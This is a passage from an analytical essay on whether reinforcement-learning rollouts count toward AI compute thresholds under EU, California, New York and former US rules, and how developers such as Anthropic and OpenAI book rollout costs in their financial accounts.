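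An omission of this size would also be hard to detect. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both a hardware estimate and an estimate from the model's design, so that a regulator can compare them. If both estimates cover only the trainer, comparing them will not reveal the missing rollouts. If only the hardware estimate includes the generator, the two will differ by 17% in the example, but the average difference across 23 models with both estimates was already about 40%.

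### What providers may leave out

Paragraph 122 lists compute that a provider need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour
- research that improves a model only through lessons that people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data
- training the "parent" models used in distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs
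- training auxiliary models, such as value functions and reward models
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

The distillation exclusion could remove the most reinforcement learning compute from the count. Under the annex, a provider that used specialist models to generate training data, as DeepSeek did for V3.2, would count the compute for generating that data but not for training the specialists, including their rollouts. Suppose the developer in the example spent its 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning on a specialist of the same size, then trained the released model on 100 billion tokens generated by that specialist. Generating the data and training on it would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, for a countable total of 9.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A provider near the threshold would therefore have a reason to train on a specialist's data, though the released model might not match one trained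 directly. V3.2 itself had further reinforcement learning after this stage.

The result would be different if the provider merged the specialist's weights with another model's, because paragraph 121 counts the compute used to train existing weights that a provider merges or starts from. The rule also affects companies that build on open models. The cumulative total for Cursor's Composer 2, for example, would include the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, whether or not Cursor knows how much Moonshot used.

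The exclusion for failed experiments might apply to R1-Zero, which took over two thirds of the R1 project's GPU-hours, although R1 kept none of its weight updates. If DeepSeek's researchers used R1-Zero only to decide what to do next, DeepSeek could leave it out under the annex. If R1 was trained on text that R1-Zero generated, generating that text would count, but R1-Zero's own training could still be excluded as that of a parent model. The total under the annex could therefore be much lower than DeepSeek's own accounting of the project's cost.

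A provider can't use this exclusion for every discarded rollout. Paragraph 120 applies when some of the generated data reaches the model, while the exclusion applies when an experiment fails and the provider discards the results. A rejected batch in a successful run would be hard to describe as a failed experiment. The rule is less clear when a run breaks down and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. The rollouts generated between that checkpoint and the breakdown did not affect the final weights, so there is a reasonable case for excluding them.

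A developer could also lower its total by publishing data. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That reason doesn't apply to a company's own rollouts, but the exclusion has no exception for them. If the developer in the example published all 8 trillion tokens, it could argue for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁴. Competitors could then train on the rollouts, which would probably deter most companies from publishing them.

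The word "purely" limits which evaluations a developer can leave out of the count. Developers often run a model on candidate tasks to find ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, and then train on those. These runs measure the model but also select its training data, so their compute should count. So should the compute used to generate evaluation transcripts that the developer later trains on.

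The exclusion for auxiliary models covers their training, but the annex has no specific rule on running them. Under the general rule, running them probably counts, because their scores determine what the model learns. A reward model as big as the policy would use another 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to process all 8 trillion tokens in the example, as much as the policy used to generate them.

The exclusion also applies when the auxiliary model is the same as the model being assessed. A provider whose model learns to grade its own answers could try to classify part of its reinforcement learning as reward model training. Paragraph 119 should prevent this, since any compute that directly contributes to the model's parameter updates should count.

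Excluding recomputation is easier to justify. An inference engine that runs short of memory may delete the stored results for a half-finished rollout and recalculate them later. Recalculating them adds nothing to the model, and an engine with more memory would not need to do it. The Commission was probably thinking of the trainer's memory limits when it wrote this exclusion, but the same reasoning applies to the generator.

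The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria even if its compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so these exclusions matter less than they otherwise would. It may also change the list of exclusions as methods develop.

### The objection to counting synthetic data

Before the Commission issued the guidelines, its AI Office sought comments through the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). One industry response, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is in the German Bundestag's lobby register. It is unsigned, but its requests concern both developing models and hosting other companies' models, so it could have come from a large cloud company or a trade association.

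The response asks the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. It argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data that ends up in a large pretraining run. A developer is unlikely to use all of a generated dataset, and the response claims that isolating the compute used to generate the part that is used is technically infeasible.

Erben and colleagues give better reasons for the same conclusion. A dataset keeps its value after one training run and can serve many models, so generating it is more like collecting data than like training. The compute behind a sample also varies with how strictly the developer filters, so the same sentence might be the best of 10 attempts or the best of 100. And a company that generates data itself should not face a higher count than one that buys equivalent data, since both benefit equally.

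For rollouts, the best answer to the industry response is that the supposedly missing connection is part of the training method. Training requires records of which policy version generated each rollout, what score it earned and what probabilities the policy gave its tokens, so the developer already has what it needs to calculate the compute. The argument about reusable data is also weaker for rollouts, because they reflect what the policy could do at one moment.

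A provider also does not have to separate out the compute for the data it used. Discarded data counts too, so the provider only needs the total number of tokens. Counting discarded data also accounts for filtering, because a developer that made 100 attempts used ten times as much compute as one that made 10, and its total should reflect that.

In principle, paragraph 120 treats data that a company buys privately like data it generates itself, because neither is publicly accessible. But the compute behind bought data is harder to count, since the buyer may not know how large the seller's model was or how many samples the seller rejected. Bought-in rollouts are easier to count. Cursor sent the weights to Fireworks and received the tokens, so it knew both the model's size and the number of tokens.

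The objection is therefore strongest for old collections of synthetic text that several teams generated with different models and documented poorly. Estimates for those may be rough, but the 30% margin is meant to allow for that. If the Commission exempted reusable datasets but still counted rollouts, developers would have a reason to generate their reinforcement learning data in advance. The final guidelines kept the rule.

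### Enforcement since August 2026

The response in the lobby register also asked for a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Erben and colleagues recommended the same figure so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. The model in the example would be far below that threshold however its compute was counted. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

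The EU amended the AI Act that summer through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its changes mainly concern high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to the compute threshold. The summary dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 2026, apparently by mistake. The European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them to 18 July 2025.

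The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its capacity to check technical claims is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

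Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August. To check whether a provider's compute total includes rollouts, the Office would need to ask for only three numbers: the model's active parameters, the tokens the generator wrote and the tokens the trainer used. It would also need to ask about specialist models, because a provider can leave their training out of its total without breaking the Commission's rules.

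## How US laws and voluntary methods count reinforcement learning

California and New York have passed laws with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Both laws mention reinforcement learning in the definition of the models they cover, but neither specifies how to count its compute.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total must include compute for the initial training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

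Developers of frontier models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

"Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating rollouts and scoring them. The phrase identifies computing by its purpose rather than by the operation the chips perform, and reinforcement learning can't happen without rollouts to score. The Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours this broader reading.

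Rollouts are part of reinforcement learning, which California's definition names. A developer that wanted a lower total could still argue that only gradient steps train a model, and that the definition, unlike the EU's recital, does not mention synthetic data generation. That omission matters more for data prepared in advance, which is harder to classify. If a developer generates 100 answers to each question, keeps the best and later fine-tunes a model on them, it is unclear whether the generation is "computing for" fine-tuning.

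Unlike the EU's recital, California's clause has no cut-off at deployment. When Cursor updates a model on customers' reactions after launch, the gradient steps are still "subsequent" reinforcement learning. As in the EU, it is unclear whether the customers' answers count.

SB 53 also separates the model's total from the developer's. The total for a model built on an open one appears to include the compute of the original run. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Reinforcement learning can be a large share of the compute used by a company like Cursor, which started from Kimi K2.5, so leaving out rollouts would lower the company's total by a larger percentage than the model's. Buying the rollouts from Fireworks probably doesn't change Cursor's total, since a company that rents computing power still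 uses it.

### Who could settle the question in California

Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to developers above the revenue limit. A court could decide what the clause covers in such a suit or in one brought by an employee. The Act bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, and an employer might argue in its defense that its compute total is too low for the Act to apply.

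No California agency can settle the question by regulation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators replaced that power with an annual report from the Department of Technology. The department can recommend a new definition, but only legislators can adopt one. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and it stopped taking public comments for that report at the end of May 2026.

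The department has to consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can apply it before training starts, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These aims conflict for rollouts, because a developer can easily count its generator's tokens, but outsiders can't check that count without the developer's logs.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as California's law, so the same arguments apply. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

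The important difference is that New York can settle the question without a lawsuit or a new law. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt implementing rules. The office could, for example, require developers to count every token their generators produce. Such a rule would not bind California, but a developer covered by both laws would have little reason to keep two totals.

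The original RAISE Act also had a cost test. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment removed the cost test and the distillation rule.

Removing the cost test could only widen the law's coverage, because a model previously had to pass both tests, but removing the distillation rule narrows it. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a specialist model and then trains a second model on the specialist's outputs. The amended Act does not specify whether the specialist's rollouts count toward the second model's total, and without the distillation rule, it is harder to argue that they do.

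### Earlier federal rules

The threshold of 10²⁶ comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order used it as a provisional trigger for reporting to the federal government, but had no clause about fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on their most advanced models, including work planned for the next six months.

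Companies would also have had to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. A cluster has the same capacity whether it trains models, generates rollouts or serves customers, so this requirement did not depend on how a company classified the work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

That same month, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted the export of some advanced models' weights and also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the count included later training such as fine-tuning but not the collection and curation of training data. A developer could have argued that generating rollouts was data collection and that discarding some was curation. The argument is weak for reinforcement learning, because the policy generates its own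 data as part of training, but the rule's wording was more open to it than California's is.

Whether rollouts counted as training could have mattered most for models built on open ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule exempted such a model unless its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If the most advanced open model had used less than 10²⁶ operations, the 2.5 × 10²⁵ limit would have applied. A company that spent 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations on gradient steps and 1.6 × 10²⁵ on rollouts would then have exceeded the limit only if rollouts counted. Rollouts would have made up more than half of the total in this example because the test left out the original pretraining.

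AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as defunct. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes guidance that the department issued instead. Part of it concerns Americans who provide services knowing that those services will assist in training AI models for companies based in China. A provider that generated rollouts for such a company would struggle to argue that it was not assisting in training.

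### The Frontier Model Forum's method

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published principles for counting training compute. Its *Issue Brief* doesn't mention reinforcement learning, rollouts or synthetic data, so developers have to extend the principles to cover them.

The Forum would leave out discarded versions and branches of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. By that reasoning, only rollouts that the trainer uses should count. But the Forum wrote the principle about versions of a model, and a discarded rollout may come from the same version as one the trainer uses.

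Reward models probably fall outside the policy's compute total, because the Forum gives each separately trained model its own total, even when the models work together in one system.

Developers may also use approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. The Forum's examples are small parts of a model's arithmetic, but the wording could let a developer leave out generation entirely if it falls within that limit. This would have made little difference for DeepSeek-R1, where rollouts were probably below 1% of total FLOP. The omitted share could be larger for a recent model, but still less than 5%.

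For initial assessments, the Forum accepts a rougher method, which multiplies a developer's chip-days by the chip's peak speed. This assumes that every chip runs at full speed, so for a generator at 5% utilisation the result would be 20 times the actual figure. A developer can therefore safely use the method to show that a model is below a threshold, but not to measure accurately how much compute its rollouts used.

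### Casper, Bailey and Schreier's principles

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) aims to close the loopholes in the Forum's method and in a draft of the EU guidelines. It would count all the compute that a developer spends "upstream of the final AI system". This rule clearly covers reward scoring and the generation of rollouts, including discarded ones, although the paper does not discuss rollouts by name. It objects to excluding discarded branches and recomputation, because a developer could use those exclusions to hide much of its work.

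Several of their other principles would also affect reinforcement learning totals:

- Developers could exclude open resources that they obtained for free. Cursor could therefore leave out the compute behind Kimi K2.5, which California and the EU would include in the model's total.
- Regulators could still count resources that the developer itself had released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. This would make it harder to lower a total by publishing rollouts first.
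- Developers could exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. Rollouts that train a model to refuse criminal requests might qualify, but the developer would have to show that they did not also make the model more capable.
- Developers could estimate the compute behind purchases from outside providers when exact figures were not available.

Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, and exceeding either would trigger a law's requirements. This would suit reinforcement learning, because rollouts often take a larger share of chip time, and therefore of cost, than of FLOP. Under New York's original cost test, a model had to exceed both limits.

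Developers would submit an itemised report to make the totals easier to check. It would give the purpose of each activity, the calculation and the reasons for any exclusion. A line for "rollout generation" would let a regulator see whether the total included it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports would be a burden and could expose sensitive information. They also accept that some work, such as basic research used in several models, does not clearly belong in any one total.

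### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI estimates training compute from outside, often with little information, and whether it counts rollout generation depends on the method. Its token formula excludes generation, but its hardware method can include it if the estimate covers the machines that generate the rollouts.

Epoch AI appears to include rollouts when it estimates companies' spending. Its *R&D vs training compute* assumes lower utilisation for reinforcement learning because the work is "inference-heavy", which makes sense only if the figure includes generation. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, Epoch AI describes training compute as hard to pin down and asks whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that generated its data.

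### Whether a more precise count is worth having

Compute would not be a good measure of capability even if rollouts were counted perfectly. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that different kinds of training give different gains for the same compute, with reasoning training as the main example. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, reinforcement learning raised the AIME score about fivefold while adding well under 1% to the model's FLOP. Including the rollouts would have raised the total by less than 0.1%.

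LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a report about AI policy, warns that more efficient training and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, nevertheless supports using compute thresholds. In its *Commentary* on the same report, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues call them an excellent initial filter and describe tests of a model's capabilities as a promising complement. On this view, a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look.

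This is a good answer to the objection that compute is an imperfect measure. A filter can tolerate rough estimates, but two developers that do the same training should not get different results because one classifies generation as inference. A rule on whether rollouts count would prevent this and take little work to follow, because developers can log the tokens they generate. Tracing every small experiment would take much more and would rarely change which models a regulator examines.

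### One training run under each rule

Suppose a developer uses 8.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the trainer uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the generator uses 1.6 × 10²⁵. The developer trains on only a quarter of the generated tokens and discards the rest, so 0.4 × 10²⁵ of the generator's compute went to rollouts used in training and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to discarded rollouts. A reward model the same size as the policy reads every rollout, which takes another 1.6 × 10²⁵. For simplicity, the trainer recomputes nothing.

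Pretraining and gradient steps add up to 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the rollouts used in training brings the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵, still below the US threshold. Including the discarded rollouts raises it to 1.08 × 10²⁶, and including the reward model as well raises it to 1.24 × 10²⁶. All four totals are far above the EU threshold.

The table uses the Forum's more precise method, which counts operations. The Forum's chip-day method would give a much higher figure. If pretraining and gradient steps ran at 40% utilisation and generation at 5%, it would give 5.5 × 10²⁶ even without the reward model, and more than half of that would come from generation.

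| Rule | Rollouts used in training | Discarded rollouts | Reward-model passes | Total (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, broad reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12.4 |
| SB 53, narrow reading | No | No | No | 9.2 |
| RAISE Act, before any rule from the new office | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 9.2 or 12.4 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | 9.2 to 12.4 |
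| Export rule (defunct), rollouts as training | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12.4 |
| Export rule (defunct), rollouts as data collection | No | No | No | 9.2 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Probably, unless the 5% allowance applies | Probably not | Probably not | 9.2 or 9.6 |
| Casper and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12.4 |
| Epoch AI, token formula | No | No | No | 9.2 |
| Epoch AI, hardware method covering all machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12.4 |

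## Anthropic's prospectus: where rollouts fall in a company's accounts

Compute thresholds are set in FLOP, but a developer also has to account for its computing in dollars. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its compute spending in autumn 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. How much such figures reveal about training depends on where the company books the cost of rollouts.

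### Cost of revenue and research

An income statement often groups expenses by purpose. Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering what the company sold in the period. For an AI developer, this is largely the cost of the computing used to answer customers. Research and development (R&D) is the cost of creating new or better products, including training models. Revenue minus cost of revenue is gross profit, and gross profit as a percentage of revenue is gross margin. The company subtracts R&D later, when it calculates operating profit.

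Under this division, rollouts belong in R&D, because no customer receives them and a developer would need them to improve its next model even if it sold nothing that quarter. The answers that Cursor gives its customers and also trains on would be a cost of revenue, because Cursor must produce them to earn its fees. The gradient steps computed from those answers would be R&D. The usual accounting division is therefore close to counting by purpose.

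The rule is harder to apply when the same machines do both kinds of work. Accountants can divide the cost using a log of every job, or they can make each cluster a cost centre and charge everything that runs there to one department. Cost centres are simple to run and easy to audit, but they charge each job according to where it ran, whatever its purpose. A company might also classify costs by the type of service it bought, which would put rollouts from an outside inference provider in cost of revenue with its other inference bills.

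Some companies instead group expenses by type, with one line for salaries, another for rent and perhaps another for compute. A compute line includes the cost of rollouts wherever they ran, but combines it with the cost of everything else the chips did.

### A ledger of 100,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 GPU-hours in a quarter. Answering customers takes 50,000, the trainer takes 10,000 and rollouts take 40,000. Of the rollout hours, 25,000 run on the training cluster and 15,000 on the serving cluster.

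| Work | Training cluster | Serving cluster | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Gradient steps | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Rollouts | 25,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 35,000 | 65,000 | 100,000 |

Training took 50,000 GPU-hours by purpose, 35,000 by location and 10,000 by operation. If every GPU-hour costs $2, the developer spent $200,000 on compute. With revenue of $250,000 and no other costs, it made $50,000 whichever method it used, but its accounts look very different:

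| Method | Training GPU-hours | R&D | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By purpose | 50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 60% |
| By location | 35,000 | $70,000 | $130,000 | 48% |
| By operation | 10,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 | 28% |

### Incentives in both directions

*Anthropic's S-1*, a preview of the filing by the investment platform Augment, calls gross margin the number that most separates optimists from pessimists about any AI lab. A high margin suggests that each extra sale brings in more than it costs, so the company could become profitable by growing or by spending less on research, while a low margin suggests that the product is expensive to deliver. In the ledger, moving all the rollouts from R&D to cost of revenue cuts the margin from 60% to 28%, so a company seeking investors has a strong reason to book them as R&D. The US research tax credit is another reason,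 because it can apply to the cost of renting computers for qualifying research.

If the developer instead records the rollouts as serving, its apparent training spend falls from $100,000 to $20,000. A company might prefer this if it wants to seem past the expensive stage of building its models, to avoid showing competitors how heavily it uses reinforcement learning, or to attract less attention from regulators.

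A company about to list its shares probably has more reason to book rollouts as R&D than to avoid doing so. Investors use gross margins to value companies, whereas neither California's law nor New York's amended one uses training cost to decide which models it covers.

Because investors and regulators receive separate reports, a developer could try to charge rollouts to R&D in its accounts, which raises its gross margin, while treating them as inference when it adds up training FLOP for a regulator, which lowers the total. The accounts would then be good evidence against the FLOP figure, because the company must have identified the rollouts as development work to charge them to R&D. It could hardly tell the regulator that it was unable to separate them from customer traffic.

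### One line for all compute

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for investors. A company files this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before its first public share sale. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November with an expected price of $70 to $78 a share.

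Accounts of the filing give a single expense for "compute and infrastructure", which came to $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026 according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figure for the first half of the year. The table below splits that half into quarters using the third quarter's total and its growth rate of 77.4%, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) takes from the amendment.

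| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.77 |

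The line covers more than serving customer requests, so the ratio of revenue to compute does not establish a gross margin, as Sacra notes. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar of revenue, so either it sold its products at a heavy loss or a large part of the compute went to developing models. The second explanation is much more likely, but the size of that part can't be determined from the total.

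Rollouts should therefore be somewhere in the $18.8 billion, along with pretraining, customer requests and Anthropic's other computing. Classifying them differently within that total doesn't change revenue per dollar of compute, the measure Anthropic uses in the filing. In the ledger above, it is $1.25 under all three methods. Unlike gross margin, this measure doesn't improve when a company relabels rollouts, but investors can't use it to tell a quarter of heavy reinforcement learning from one in which serving customers became more expensive.

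Knowing who supplied the chips would not help much either. Forlini (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built an "orchestration layer", software that decides which of its workloads to run on which chips across several cloud companies. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, including at Colossus, the cluster on which xAI ran the reinforcement learning for Grok 4. A bill for that capacity shows where the chips were and how much Anthropic paid, but not whether Anthropic used them to answer customers, generate rollouts or compute gradients.

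One report suggests that Anthropic does separate some of these costs. Palazzolo's newsletter *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published after the filing, refers to an 85% margin in its headline. Revenue minus all compute was only 45% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the 85% applied to all revenue in that period, the costs deducted could be at most $2.4 billion, which would leave out at least $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion of compute. The 85% may apply to only some of Anthropic's sales, in which case this calculation doesn't hold.

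A margin that leaves out so much compute would depend heavily on how Anthropic books rollouts. Each $100 million of rollouts counted as a serving cost would lower a first-half margin by about 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic would therefore have an incentive to exclude them, and good grounds to, since no customer bought them. But the margin alone would not show whether Anthropic had excluded all rollouts or only those that ran outside its serving clusters.

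### The call for token figures

The day after the filing's first amendment, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, urged the SEC to ask Anthropic for more disclosure. They direct the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for more openness from AI companies. They regard the filing as a precedent for other labs that plan to go public, and so think its omissions matter as much as its contents.

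Part of their complaint concerns the companies that finance Anthropic, sell its models and supply its compute. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft account for over 40% of Anthropic's revenue, but the filing does not break down what Anthropic earns through each company or pays to each. At the time, Anthropic had also not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SEC staff asked SpaceX in May whether it had considered filing its compute agreement with Anthropic.

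The other part bears more directly on rollouts. Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to report how many tokens its models process for customers, its revenue and cost per token, and how much of its contracted computing capacity has been delivered and is in use. They base this on the oil and gas industry, where producers must already report how much they extract, the average price they receive and their average production cost, all under common definitions. They also want a common definition of a token so that investors can compare companies.

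With these figures, an outsider could multiply customer tokens by the cost per token to get the cost of serving, then subtract that from the compute line. The remainder would cover model development, idle capacity and other uses, with rollouts still mixed in with pretraining and experiments.

For this to work, companies would have to agree on the meaning of "cost" as well as "token". Suppose the developer in the ledger wrote 10 billion tokens for customers. Its cost per million tokens is $10 if it counts only the hours spent answering customers, $13 if it counts the whole cost of the serving cluster, and $18 if it treats everything except gradient steps as inference. One company could report a cost 80% higher than another with identical machines and customers. A rule that excluded rollouts from the serving cost would prevent this, and to follow it, a company would need to know how many GPU-hours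 its rollouts used.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the article. It went public later the same month.

Labs could fairly object that disclosing cost per token would show competitors how efficient their systems are, and that customers could use the figure to bargain for lower prices. Reporting total serving cost without the number of tokens would reveal less. Investors could still calculate a gross margin, and outsiders could still subtract the serving cost to get the same remainder.

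### OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax

OpenAI had not filed public accounts when the journalist Ed Zitron reported its audited statements for 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

OpenAI's reported figures, unlike Anthropic's compute line, include a cost of revenue. About 81% of that cost went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Microsoft also received close to half of OpenAI's total costs, or roughly $17 billion. If all $17 billion were in cost of revenue, that line would be about $21 billion, and OpenAI would have spent $1.60 to deliver each dollar of sales. A good part of the money paid to Microsoft was probably booked under other lines, mainly R&D, and some of it may not have been for compute.

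OpenAI therefore probably divided one supplier's charges between serving and development, as the usual accounting division requires. That would put rollouts in R&D. But the published totals would look the same if OpenAI had divided the charges by cluster, in which case rollouts on serving machines would be in cost of revenue.

Two Chinese labs much smaller than Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax, were already public by then. SemiAnalysis counts them as the first AI labs to list in 2026. They listed in Hong Kong, where a prospectus may divide compute into training and inference. That split would be more informative than a single line, but readers still could not tell where either company puts rollouts unless it defined "training" in a way that mentioned reinforcement learning or the generation of training data.

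Different accounting standards can also make the figures hard to compare. Under US rules, a company generally records research and development as an expense immediately. International standards, which many companies in Hong Kong use, require a company to treat development spending as an asset once the project meets certain conditions, such as being technically feasible and likely to earn money. If a model met those conditions, the cost of its rollouts would reach the income statement gradually, over the years the company expects to use the model. A fall in R&D expense could mean the company was generating fewer rollouts or spreading their cost over more years.

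| Company | Compute figures | Where rollouts would go |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One reported line for compute and infrastructure | Within that line; their share is unclear |
| OpenAI | Cost of revenue and total costs, as reported by the press | R&D if divided by purpose; the method is unclear |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Possibly separate training and inference costs | Depends on how each company defines training |

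### A cost convention or a false report

The developer in the ledger could charge 65,000 GPU-hours to its serving department without misleading anyone, even though 15,000 of them went to rollouts. The serving team runs those machines, pays for them out of its budget and decides how many to buy, so the whole cost of its cluster is the right number for controlling its spending.

The same number becomes misleading if the developer calls it "the cost of answering customers". In the ledger, that label overstates the cost by 30% and lowers the gross margin by 12 percentage points. This may be an innocent mistake, since the finance department may not know that the serving cluster also generates rollouts, but it is a false report if someone who does know approves the label.

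There is more than one reasonable way to book rollouts that run on otherwise idle machines. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that until recently it mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. A company in that position pays for its serving GPUs whether or not customers use them. If rollouts use 15,000 hours that would otherwise have been idle, the company needs a rule for idle time, as with ROSE's shared GPUs, and could charge all of those hours to R&D or none. Either choice is defensible if the company explains it and applies it consistently.

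A sudden change of method deserves more suspicion, especially just before a share sale. The developer would raise its gross margin from 48% to 60% by switching from counting by location to counting by purpose, without serving customers more cheaply. The new method might well be better, but the company would need to restate earlier periods so that investors could see that the business had not improved. A developer could also move rollouts to its serving cluster to make its training budget look smaller. Every entry in its location-based accounts would be true, and only internal messages or the lack of an engineering reason for the move would reveal the intention.

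Auditing gives investors some protection, but less than they might assume. The annual accounts in Anthropic's filing are audited, but those for the first nine months of 2026, including the $18.8 billion, are not. Cape Fear Advisors also notes that auditors don't have to name critical audit matters, the areas they found hardest to check, until a newly listed company's first annual report. The allocation of compute could be one of these if it depends on difficult judgements and is large enough to matter to investors.

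### From dollars to FLOP

Even accounts that put every rollout in the right place would not give a regulator the number it needs, because the amount of arithmetic done in a GPU-hour varies. If the GPUs in the ledger are H800s, and the trainer runs at 40% of peak speed and the generator at 5%, as in the earlier examples, one GPU-hour of training does as much arithmetic as eight GPU-hours of generation.

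| Method | Training GPU-hours | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| By purpose | 50,000 | 2.1 × 10²² |
| By location | 35,000 | 1.9 × 10²² |
| By operation | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |

Counting by operation instead of by purpose leaves out 80% of the training cost in dollars but only a third of the FLOP. A regulator who relied on the accounts would therefore greatly overestimate how much omitting rollouts lowers a FLOP total.

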